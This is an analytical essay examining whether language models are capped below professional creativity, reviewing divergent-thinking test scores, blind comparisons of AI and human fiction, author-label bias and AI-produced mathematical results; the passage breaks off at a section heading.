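Someone who thinks creativity requires intention or experience can reject machine creativity however high a model scores. If a model wrote a novel that scored 0.81 on Cropley's scale, Runco could still call it artificial and Holyoak could still call it fake. Their view doesn't depend on the 0.25 ceiling. It also doesn't support the ceiling, because a maker's lack of feelings doesn't determine how original or effective a text is. Cropley's conclusion is more generous to AI than theirs, since he allows that a model can be about as creative as a good amateur.

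The two positions would be connected if a maker's lack of experience made the work itself worse. Perhaps a writer who has never grieved can't write about grief as well as one who has. Evidence for that would support some limit on models' creativity, but not the specific limit of 0.25.

| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does creativity require intention or experience? | A choice of definition |
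| Is a poem worth less if nobody lived it? | A judgment about what people value in art |
| Does a lack of experience make the work worse? | Comparisons by experts who don't know who or what made each work |
| Can a model find a worthwhile problem by itself? | Trials that give it a broad aim but no specific problem |
| Does using AI reduce a maker's personal growth? | Long-term studies that assign people at random to work with or without AI |

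Even the trials of problem finding would require some agreement about definitions, because a critic could count the broad aim as a prompt. Surveys can show how people use the word "creative", but not whether they use it well. In one survey that Pearson and colleagues cite, people who thought an artificial system had more agency also tended to think it was more creative. Whether an AI system is conscious is a very hard factual question, and the answer would affect whether the system counts as creative only if the definition of creativity requires consciousness.

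## How models score on creativity tests

Researchers can check Cropley's claim by giving people and models the same task. Most of the available tests measure divergent thinking, and most of the people who take them are students or members of the public. If Cropley is right, models' scores should rise with each generation and then level off above the average person's but below those of skilled professionals.

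### Ten unrelated words

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, the test that Cropley gave to ChatGPT in 2023. The participants came from five English-speaking countries, mostly the United States, and had heard about the study through the news, social media or word of mouth.

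Each person or model lists ten nouns as different from one another as possible, avoiding names and technical terms. A program then scores the first seven valid words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in a huge collection of web text, so words with similar uses have similar lists. To find the distance between two words, the program subtracts the cosine of the angle between their lists from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. "Cat" is much closer to "dog" than to "democracy". The score is the average distance over all 21 pairs, and it usually falls between 50 and 100.

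The researchers ran each model 500 times, starting a new conversation each time. In their main comparison, GPT-4 scored above the human average and Gemini Pro scored about the same as it. A wider comparison covered models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several scored above the human average, but none scored above the average for the top half of people, and the averages for the top quarter and top tenth were higher still. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.5 increased its average score to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

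Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that fears of AI soon replacing creative professionals are premature. But the gap between models and the top half of people is smaller than it sounds. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model can beat three-quarters of people and still score below that average. The comparison also slightly favours people, because the researchers picked the top half by their scores on this same test. That group includes people who scored high by luck, while a model's average includes all its bad runs.

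The gap also appears at too low a level to support Cropley. Far fewer than half of the public could do creative work professionally, so a model that can't match the average of the top half would be well below the professional boundary. If that were the limit for AI, Cropley's ceiling would be too high.

The same researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Vicuna, write haikus, film synopses and very short stories, then used a program to measure how far apart in meaning the words of each text were. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three, but haikus and synopses by people scored higher than the models'. The human texts came from a poetry website and a film database, so their writers were probably more practised than the people who took the word test. The human haikus also strayed further from nature, the form's traditional subject, which may partly explain their high scores.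 A poet can score higher by ignoring the form's rules, so the measure is a poor guide to effectiveness.

### Whether scores have stopped rising

In *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, which came out four days before Cropley's article, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta reported no sign that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months. They tested 14 models in February and March 2025. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 on the word task, whereas GPT-4 had averaged 84.6 in a 2023 study by other researchers.

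The researchers also used the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for new uses for everyday objects. Every model beat the average person, with average ranks between the 66th and 78th percentiles, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top 10% of human scores.

The evidence that progress had stopped is weak, although the scores look like a plateau below the best people. On the alternative uses task, the comparison with 2023 covered only five objects, and the 2025 average was higher (3.67 compared with 3.22), though the difference just missed statistical significance. The word task comparison drew on separate studies, which may have run the test differently.

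That can make a large difference. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the word task to 55 models. GPT-4o averaged 84.5, seven points more than Haase and colleagues had found. That gap is larger than the standard deviation among people, which is 6.4.

Comparing models within one study is safer. In Schapiro and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 78.9, GPT-4o 84.5, GPT-5 89.7 and GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, 91.7. People in the comparison sample averaged 78.4. If people's scores followed a bell curve, GPT-5.4's average would be higher than about 98% of them.

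This result only partly reverses the 100,000-person result. The new instructions left out the rule against technical terms, and GPT-5.4 used words such as "quasar" and "antibody". GPT-4-turbo, which had done much worse than GPT-4 in the earlier study, averaged 87.9 in this one, so some of the improvement must come from how the researchers ran the test. But scores rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 under the same conditions, which is good evidence that they had not peaked by early 2025.

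*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models, with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, on the word task and on writing plot summaries for 250 real films. Larger models scored higher on both, but each increase in size helped less. Taken literally, the fitted curves peak at about 95 billion parameters for the word lists and 530 billion for the plots, and then fall. However, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down eventually, and they had to rely on rough estimates of the size of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

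These results suggest that making models bigger won't by itself keep raising scores. They don't show a fixed limit, since developers also change how they train models. Zhuo and colleagues also had a stronger human sample, 26,585 people who averaged 80.9. GPT-5.4's score of 91.7 would be at about the 95th percentile of that group.

### Words that also have to fit

The Divergent Association Task measures little besides novelty. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) compared models' answers with nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. They measured the distance between words with a program that is less sensitive to rare words, and no family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature.

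Schapiro and colleagues used a short program that starts from a random noun and repeatedly adds the word furthest, on average, from those it already has. The program averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the language models under the same scoring. Since a short program can score this high, a very high score doesn't undermine Cropley's argument.

Nakajima and colleagues added a cue word so that the test would also measure effectiveness. The model has to list ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible but all relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The test still scores novelty by the distance between the words, and it scores appropriateness by their similarity to the cue.

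Across 539 cues, every model's words were more appropriate than random ones. Smaller, faster models tended to produce more novel words and larger models more appropriate ones, and no model family was best at both. This resembles the trade-off Cropley describes. The researchers suspect that scale and post-training push the larger models towards safe answers, but they say their results don't establish the cause.

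Schapiro and colleagues repeated the cue test with newer models. Both scales in the table run from 0 to 200, and an appropriateness score of 100 means no similarity to the cue.

| Model | Novelty | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.7 | 132.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 144.5 |
| GPT-5 | 69.8 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 63.2 | 147.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.5 | 145.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 68.6 | 143.7 |

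The trade-off between novelty and appropriateness appears again, but model size doesn't explain it, since the smallest GPT-5.4 model scores lowest of the three on novelty. GPT-5.4 scores 4 points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo on novelty but nearly 11 points higher on appropriateness, which suggests some progress.

Part of the trade-off is geometric and would affect anyone who took the test. Seven words can't all be very similar to the cue and also very different from one another. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the cue, their average distance from one another can't exceed 42. At 0.4, which is typical of these models, the limit is 98, far above the models' scores. Real words may not come close to that limit, but geometry alone doesn't explain why the models don't score higher.

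We can't convert these numbers to Cropley's scale, because appropriateness here only requires a word to be related to the cue, which is a much lower standard than being useful. The human sample, 99 responses from 11 people, is also too small to locate a ceiling. In that small sample, the larger models' responses were closer to the cue than the people's were.

### Ratings of ideas and stories

Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research on language models and creativity up to June 2026. They express each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means the average model response outscores about 70% of people, and a g of 2.6 means it outscores more than 99%. A negative g means people scored higher on average.

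| Task | Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | Originality, with the model's extra answers removed afterwards | 2.61 |
| Interpreting abstract figures | Variety of interpretations | 0.74 |
| Alternative uses | Originality, with equal numbers of answers from the start | 0.70 |
| Ten unrelated words | Model against the average person | 0.52 |
| Ten unrelated words | Model against the top half of people | −0.88 |
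| Interpreting abstract figures | Creativity as people rated it | −1.31 |

Huang and colleagues found only four independent comparisons with average people, shown in the first four rows, and did not combine them because the tasks and measures differ so much. The two results for alternative uses may differ partly because the studies handled the number of answers differently. In one, the model produced as many ideas as it could, and the researchers sampled from them to match each person's total. In the other, the model had the same limit as people from the start, and its advantage was much smaller.

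Huang and colleagues warn that the models may have seen good answers to the Alternative Uses Test during training, because the test is older than any language model. They also warn that most of the studies tested models from the time of GPT-4 or earlier, so the results may not apply to models that reason in text before answering.

In the last row, which is the most relevant to Cropley's argument, the model's interpretations of the figures were more varied than people's, but raters found people's more creative. A model can therefore score higher than people on variety or distance even when human judges find people's answers to the same task more creative.

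Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested automatic measures of creativity on short stories. They used 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a public collection of stories written in response to prompts, and another 100 written by five language models. Human readers rated all the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. For creativity, the AI stories averaged 3.27 and the human ones 3.16, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Creativity Index, a published measure, had almost no correlation (0.07) with the readers' ratings of creativity.

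They also calculated perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are to a language model. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost all of the 11 qualities that readers rated. If improbable words made a story seem more novel, as Cropley's calculation assumes, perplexity should have a clear positive correlation with the ratings for novelty or surprise. People seem to judge a story's novelty by something other than how predictable its words are.

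An AI judge did no better than the formulas. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, and its ratings for surprise barely correlated with the human readers' ratings. Studies that rely on AI judges could therefore overstate how creative people would find the models.

### The same answers again and again

Language models repeat the same answers far more than a group of people does. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, and "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's. The most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them.

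The newer models also repeat the same words across lists. GPT-5.4 included "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists at a temperature of 1, and in all 40 at a temperature of 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in every list at all three temperatures that Schapiro and colleagues tried.

Post-training seems to be a major reason models give similar answers each time. The same researchers compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average score on the word task rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the average number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

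However, a model can score high without much repetition. Command R+, an older model from Cohere, averaged 87.7 and used 351 different words in 40 lists at a temperature of 1. Across all the models, scores on the word task didn't significantly predict how varied a model's answers to ordinary open-ended requests were, but they did predict how models ranked on three tests of creative writing.

The comparison with people needs care because it sets one model's answers against those of thousands of people. A person who took the test 500 times would also repeat some words, though they could remember their earlier lists and avoid reusing those words. But millions of people use the same few models, so comparing a model with a crowd is the right way to judge AI's effect on a culture. Haase and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which stories people wrote with ChatGPT's help were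 more alike than stories people wrote alone.

The sameness of models' answers is a better argument for Cropley's view than his formula is. A reader who has seen 20 of GPT-5.4's lists will expect "quasar" in the next one. But low variety across many answers doesn't stop any single answer from being good, and the first list with "quasar" could still surprise someone. Different post-training might also reduce the repetition, since the models were much more varied before post-training.

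### Drawings

In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026) compared an image generator from the Stable Diffusion family with 27 visual artists and 26 people without artistic training. Each person imagined pictures based on 12 abstract shapes and drew one for each shape. The generator then made pictures from the same shapes. Its instructions included a person's idea in one condition but not in the other.

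A group of 255 people rated the pictures for originality, vividness and three other qualities without knowing who or what had made them. The artists' pictures scored highest, followed by the non-artists'. AI pictures based on human ideas scored slightly lower than the non-artists' pictures, but the difference in overall creativity was not statistically significant. AI pictures made without a human idea scored clearly lowest.

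The unguided AI therefore scored below even untrained people, well short of the boundary between amateurs and professionals. Adding a human idea closed most of that gap, so the program's main weakness seems to have been deciding what to draw. Rondini and colleagues tested only one image generator and didn't try using a language model to supply the ideas, so we can't tell how much of the gap another program could close.

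Even if the generator falls short of artists, this result can't support Cropley's derivation, which relies on next-token probabilities. The generator gradually turns random dots into a picture instead of choosing one token after another.

### The gap at the top

Huang and colleagues suggest that the best people may beat language models because of an architectural limitation. They argue that a model learns what is typical of its training text, while the most creative human answers are by definition outliers. This is close to Cropley's view, but the gap between the best people and the models shifts when researchers change the model or the task, and a fixed limit should stay in about the same place.

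How models compare with people on word tasks has changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, and it also depends on whether we look at averages or best attempts. In Haase and colleagues' results, the average word list from the 14 models ranked at the 60th percentile of people, but individual lists ranged from the bottom 1% to the 99.8th percentile.

Scores also depend on the task. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that the best AI idea scored 58% higher than the best human one. The averages for the top 5% of ideas, 0.53 for AI and 0.37 for people, are more informative, because a single best idea depends heavily on luck and on how many ideas each side produced. The researchers think models may do better at finding practical solutions, which can draw on knowledge from many fields, than at naming unrelated words.

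I think the tests explain most of the apparent gap at the top, and the age of the models explains much of the rest. The tests can't rule out Cropley's ceiling, though, because they don't show where professional-level creativity begins. According to research that Schapiro and colleagues cite, people's scores on the Alternative Uses Test correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with the creative achievements they report, which means the scores account for less than 5% of the variation in those achievements. A model could therefore outscore nearly everyone on such a test and still be unable to write a publishable story.

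Newer and broader tests also don't measure whether an idea would work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers several domains, including problem solving, humour and figurative language. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score highest overall, but no model leads in every domain. The benchmark also compares models with 201 people on tasks that include metaphors, short stories and design problems. An AI judge removes answers that are off the task, and the scoring then covers only novelty and variety, so an original design that would never work could still score well.

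## AI writing compared with professional writing

Cropley places the ceiling on AI creativity at the boundary between amateur and professional work. In the arts, the most direct test is to have trained writers and models write the same thing, then have expert readers choose between the results without knowing who wrote them. Researchers have done this for short passages. There is less evidence on longer and more original fiction, and some of it favours human writers.

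### Trained writers against three models

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. The MFA is usually the highest degree in creative writing. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that the writers were aged 25 to 35 and that almost all had published in literary magazines such as *The Yale Review*. Several have since signed contracts with major publishers. If fiction writers become professionals roughly when magazines start to accept their stories, these writers are professionals, though early in their careers.

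The writers wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The summary for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie described a dinner party at which the heroine, emboldened by white wine, tells liberal guests about being Black in America and dating a white person. They earned $75 a passage and could take as long as they liked.

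GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specialised collection of text. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passage to be recreated.

Readers then saw a human passage beside an AI one and chose the better written. In a separate task, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who served as experts and never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

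### What the readers chose

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 42 to 58, or 0.72. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers prefer the human passages. These ratios are the square of the ordinary odds, so they make a modest preference look large.

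| AI text | Readers | Question | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA-trained | Quality | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted | MFA-trained | Style | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted | General | Style | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | Quality | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | Style | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General | Quality | 5.42 | 70% |
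| Fine-tuned | General | Style | 16.65 | 80% |

The study gives the last four percentages, and the first four follow from the ratios by the same arithmetic.

When the AI was only prompted, trained readers chose the human passage almost three times out of four. After it was fine-tuned, they slightly preferred the AI on quality and clearly preferred it on style. The preference on quality is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI between 52% and 63% of the time. All the comparisons also rest on only 30 fine-tuned passages, one for each author. A cautious reading is that the fine-tuned model wrote at least as well as the trained writers on this task.

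Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI writing in 62% of cases after the AI was fine-tuned. These figures seem to count whichever passage won most of the three expert votes on each pair, and a majority vote makes any preference look stronger than it does in the individual votes.

The general readers had favoured the AI on quality even before fine-tuning, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and how well a passage conveyed a character's inner life. The experts'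 criteria are closer to the standards an editor would apply, so their choices are the better guide to professional quality.

Some of the experts were shaken by their own choices. In interviews with 21 of them, many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing, and some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it.

### Why fine-tuning reversed the result

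The researchers cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and fine-tuned the model to produce the passage from the description. The fine-tuned versions had the same kind of network as ordinary GPT-4o and still wrote one token at a time, and the temperature was 1 for both. Fine-tuning changed only the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token.

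Chakrabarty and colleagues think ordinary post-training left GPT-4o with a safe, rather polite voice. Adding sample passages to the prompt was not enough to overcome habits like this. Asked to write like Junot Díaz, whose prose mixes Spanish, English and slang, Gemini produced an oddly poetic passage full of clichés, and the trained readers preferred the human version. The fine-tuned model used Spanish slang for comic effect, and the readers preferred its version to the human one.

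Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher Pangram rated the likelihood that a prompted passage was written by AI, the less the trained readers liked it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, so most of the readers' dislike must have had other causes.

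Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text had little connection to how often readers chose the AI. The AI trained on only two books by Tony Tulathimutte and on 22 by Haruki Murakami. The median cost per author, including generating 100,000 words, was $81.

The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable. The prompting results combine three models and 50 authors, whereas the fine-tuning results come from one model and 30 authors. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. But these differences seem too small to explain why trained readers chose the AI 27% of the time with prompting and 58% with fine-tuning.

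This reversal is a problem for Cropley's view that expert-level work would require a new architecture, because further training removed the gap between the model and trained writers without changing how the model generates text. The prompted models were well below trained writers, as he predicts, and someone who had tested only those models might have blamed the way they generate text.

### Cropley's best defence

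Cropley can still object that this experiment did not measure novelty. The instructions for judging quality listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness, which together come close to what his formula calls effectiveness (E). The formula allows a model's output to be highly effective, provided that its novelty falls to match. Under it, a flawless imitation would be highly effective but score close to zero for creativity.

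The task also left little room for novelty, because someone else had already done the inventing that matters most in fiction. Each passage imitated the voice of a known author, such as Atwood, and the characters and events came from the summary. Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly argue that the task still requires originality, because the writer has to choose the words, syntax and narrative framing.

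The human writers worked under the same restrictions, so the comparison is a fair test of execution, but it may not have shown them at their best. Creative writing programmes encourage students to find their own voice, and this task required the writers to suppress theirs. The writers also had 20 sample passages and whatever they remembered of an author's books, while each fine-tuned model had trained on all of that author's books.

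Length is another limitation, because a 450-word passage doesn't need a developing plot or a satisfying ending. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the models they tested couldn't keep a long narrative coherent and well plotted without help, though they expect later models to do so.

This defence preserves the ceiling on creativity but somewhat weakens the broader claims in the university's press release. Ghostwriters and writers hired for an established series are professionals, and they also work in someone else's voice, often from someone else's outline. A language model did a short version of that job at least as well as writers with graduate training, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that a model "will always produce something average".

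The decline in clichés is also a problem for Cropley's argument. Clichés are very familiar phrases, so prose with fewer clichés and higher quality looks like an improvement in both novelty and effectiveness. He could reply, as he could about OLMo-7B, that prompted GPT-4o started well below the ceiling, but then the results of prompting alone can't be evidence for the ceiling either.

### The Villanova study

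Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete stories with a much larger group of general readers. Their paper, *Bot or not*, appeared in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* and attracted wide press coverage in August 2026. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) discussed the same paper on 2 December, calling it "a new study".

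*AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a study in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's stories were versions it generated from the three human ones, according to 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). On average, readers rated the AI stories higher for both quality and engagement.

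In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other; random guessing would give 50%. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not. Holloway, in *News Summary*, finds the result for literature more worrying. Together, these results suggest that the AI stories have recognisable features, but that readers learn to spot them by using AI rather than by reading fiction.

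Weisberg suggests that readers may like AI writing because it is clearer and easier to process. The AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to work them out. If so, the higher ratings suggest that the AI writing is effective for a general audience, and perhaps less original.

*Bot or not* concludes in its abstract that AI "can generate human-level creative work". That is a reasonable summary of the ratings, but it doesn't settle whether AI is capped below the professional level, because three human stories can't represent professional fiction and ChatGPT started from stories that people had invented. General readers in the MFA experiment also preferred prompted AI to human writing on quality, but trained readers strongly disagreed, so the Villanova result might be quite different if editors were the judges.

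### The effect of author labels

Sears and Weisberg also told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, which was sometimes false. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, regardless of the actual author. Those with a more positive view of AI tended to give higher ratings to stories labeled as AI-written.

Other research has found the same bias. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, and some believed a person had written them. An AI label lowered ratings for both poetry and prose, across different emotional tones and characters ranging from humans to aliens and robots. Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Messingschlager and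 Appel in which readers were less absorbed in stories set in the present day when the label named an AI author rather than a human one. The effect was smaller for science fiction.

Language models also show the bias toward writing labeled as human. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) describes how Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people and a panel of models which of two texts better captured a given style. They sometimes swapped the labels, so that the AI's text was labeled as human. The same text received significantly different ratings depending on its label.

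Cropley sets out to judge products without regard to their makers, so by his own standard, labeling a text as AI-written should make no difference. Bias against AI writing is a reason to discount the opinions of critics who know they are reading it, because they would probably find it inferior even if it were equally good. Their verdicts would then look like evidence of a ceiling on AI creativity.

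### Original fiction

Blind tests with original stories avoid the objection about imitation. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 readers rated them, and AI wrote three of the four highest-rated stories, including the top one. On average, readers identified the origin of only three of the eight.

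This comes closer to testing Cropley's claim, because the human writers were established professionals and nobody had to imitate a famous author's style. But eight stories is a very small sample, however many people read them. If half were by AI, a random ranking would put at least three AI stories in the top four about a quarter of the time. The readers were also fantasy fans, not editors, and a 350-word story has room for one good idea and little development.

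In older comparisons, AI did clearly worse than professional writers. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which professional writers assessed stories with a set of creativity tests. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as stories by successful authors. The paper also cites a comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones, in which the GPT poems relied heavily on rhyme, four-line stanzas and a narrow vocabulary. *Fabula* (2026) lists other complaints from writers, including moralising, predictable endings and a lack of subtext, but adds that newer models seem to be improving.

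### Longer stories by newer models

The best evidence for Cropley comes from *StoryScope*, in which Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied longer fiction by newer models. They took 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies and had a model work out a writing prompt from each. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote their own stories from the prompts. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words, more than ten times the length of the passages in the MFA experiment.

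The researchers wanted to compare storytelling rather than prose style. They used language models to describe each story by 304 features, such as how often the narrative jumps in time, whether the hero's choices or outside events resolve the plot, and how much a revelation changes the meaning of earlier scenes. A separate program, given only the features unrelated to style, distinguished human stories from AI ones with a score of 93.2 out of 100.

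The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. The human stories also varied more than the five models' stories, which clustered together. Each model also had its own habits. For example, Claude's plots escalated very little, and GPT often used gossip to move the plot along.

Russell and colleagues use the rarity of a story's combination of features as a rough measure of originality. On average, published human stories were at the 71st percentile for rarity and stories by recent models at the 49th. This gap in novelty concerns plot and structure, where much of a story's originality lies. A preference for AI prose therefore isn't enough to refute Cropley, because a model can write sentences that readers like while making the same narrative choices as other models.

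However, the rarity scores may exaggerate the gap because five out of every six stories in the collection are by AI. A choice that models avoid could look rare even if human authors make it routinely. The scores also don't measure quality, and nobody rated how good the stories were. Despite the different averages, AI and human scores could still overlap considerably. The study shows only that AI stories are usually more conventional, whereas a ceiling at the professional level would require that no AI story is as original and as good as professional work.

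The models also wrote from a single prompt, without fine-tuning. In the MFA experiment, fine-tuning transformed the style of short passages, but it might do much less for plot. Russell and colleagues found that the program recognised AI stories almost as well (93.9) after they were edited to improve their style, because the plots stayed the same. A direct test would be to fine-tune a recent model on whole stories, give it only a broad theme, and have editors judge the results blind against new stories by professionals, scoring originality and quality separately.

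AI prose was still recognisable in late 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models can identify AI writing from a single sample about as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. This does not by itself show that AI writing is predictable, because the same models can also name the people who wrote some human texts, and critics usually admire a recognisable voice in a novelist.

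### Publishers, prizes and sales

Publishers and prize judges decide for themselves what counts as professional work. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated, according to Russell and colleagues. In May, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI. If any such suspicion is right, a model's text has already met a professional standard. But an accusation or a detector's score doesn't prove how someone wrote a story. Even a correct one wouldn't show how much a person planned, selected and rewrote, and Cropley's ceiling applies only to what a model produces alone.

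Holloway describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than the others. Sales also depend on covers, advertising and an author's existing readers, so the difference may have little to do with the writing.

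## Discoveries in mathematics and computer science

Mathematical proofs are easier to score than stories because their novelty and correctness are easier to establish. A correct answer to a question that has stayed open for decades is new to everyone. A proof is either correct or not, and a computer can now check every step if the proof is written in a language called Lean. People still have to judge whether the question was important, since anyone can make up a problem that nobody has bothered to solve.

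AI began to settle important questions within a year of Cropley's article. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and in August OpenAI solved ten more open problems. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2026) recalls saying on 1 September that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. He expected that to take a long time, but a week later OpenAI announced a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

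### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The result most relevant to Cropley's claim concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Suppose a cook must make *n* yes-or-no decisions about a banquet, such as whether to serve fish. Each guest names three conditions and is happy if the menu meets at least one of them. The problem is to determine whether some menu would please every guest. The cook could try all 2^*n* menus, but there are about a billion for 30 decisions and a billion billion for 60.

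In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Computer scientists used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems were also hard.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a constant factor, the exponent in the new running time is:

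*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

This is about 66% of *n* when *n* is 2^100 and 13% when *n* is 2^10,000, using logarithms to base 2 and leaving out the constant. The percentage keeps falling towards zero, which would be impossible if the hypothesis were true.

Anthropic released its own refutation the same week. According to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. It wrote 14 million tokens in the process, about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The site hosting the paper labels it mostly AI-generated and lists "some parts" of it as understood by people.

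Both companies also produced Lean proofs. Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the statement in OpenAI's version and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound.

Cropley's claim covers what a model produces by itself, which includes Anthropic's core algorithm. His formula would still give it at most 0.25, as it would any other text. To defend that score, he would have to call the algorithm either unoriginal, although nobody had found one like it in 27 years, or ineffective, although a computer has checked that it works as the paper describes.

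### How Anthropic's algorithm works

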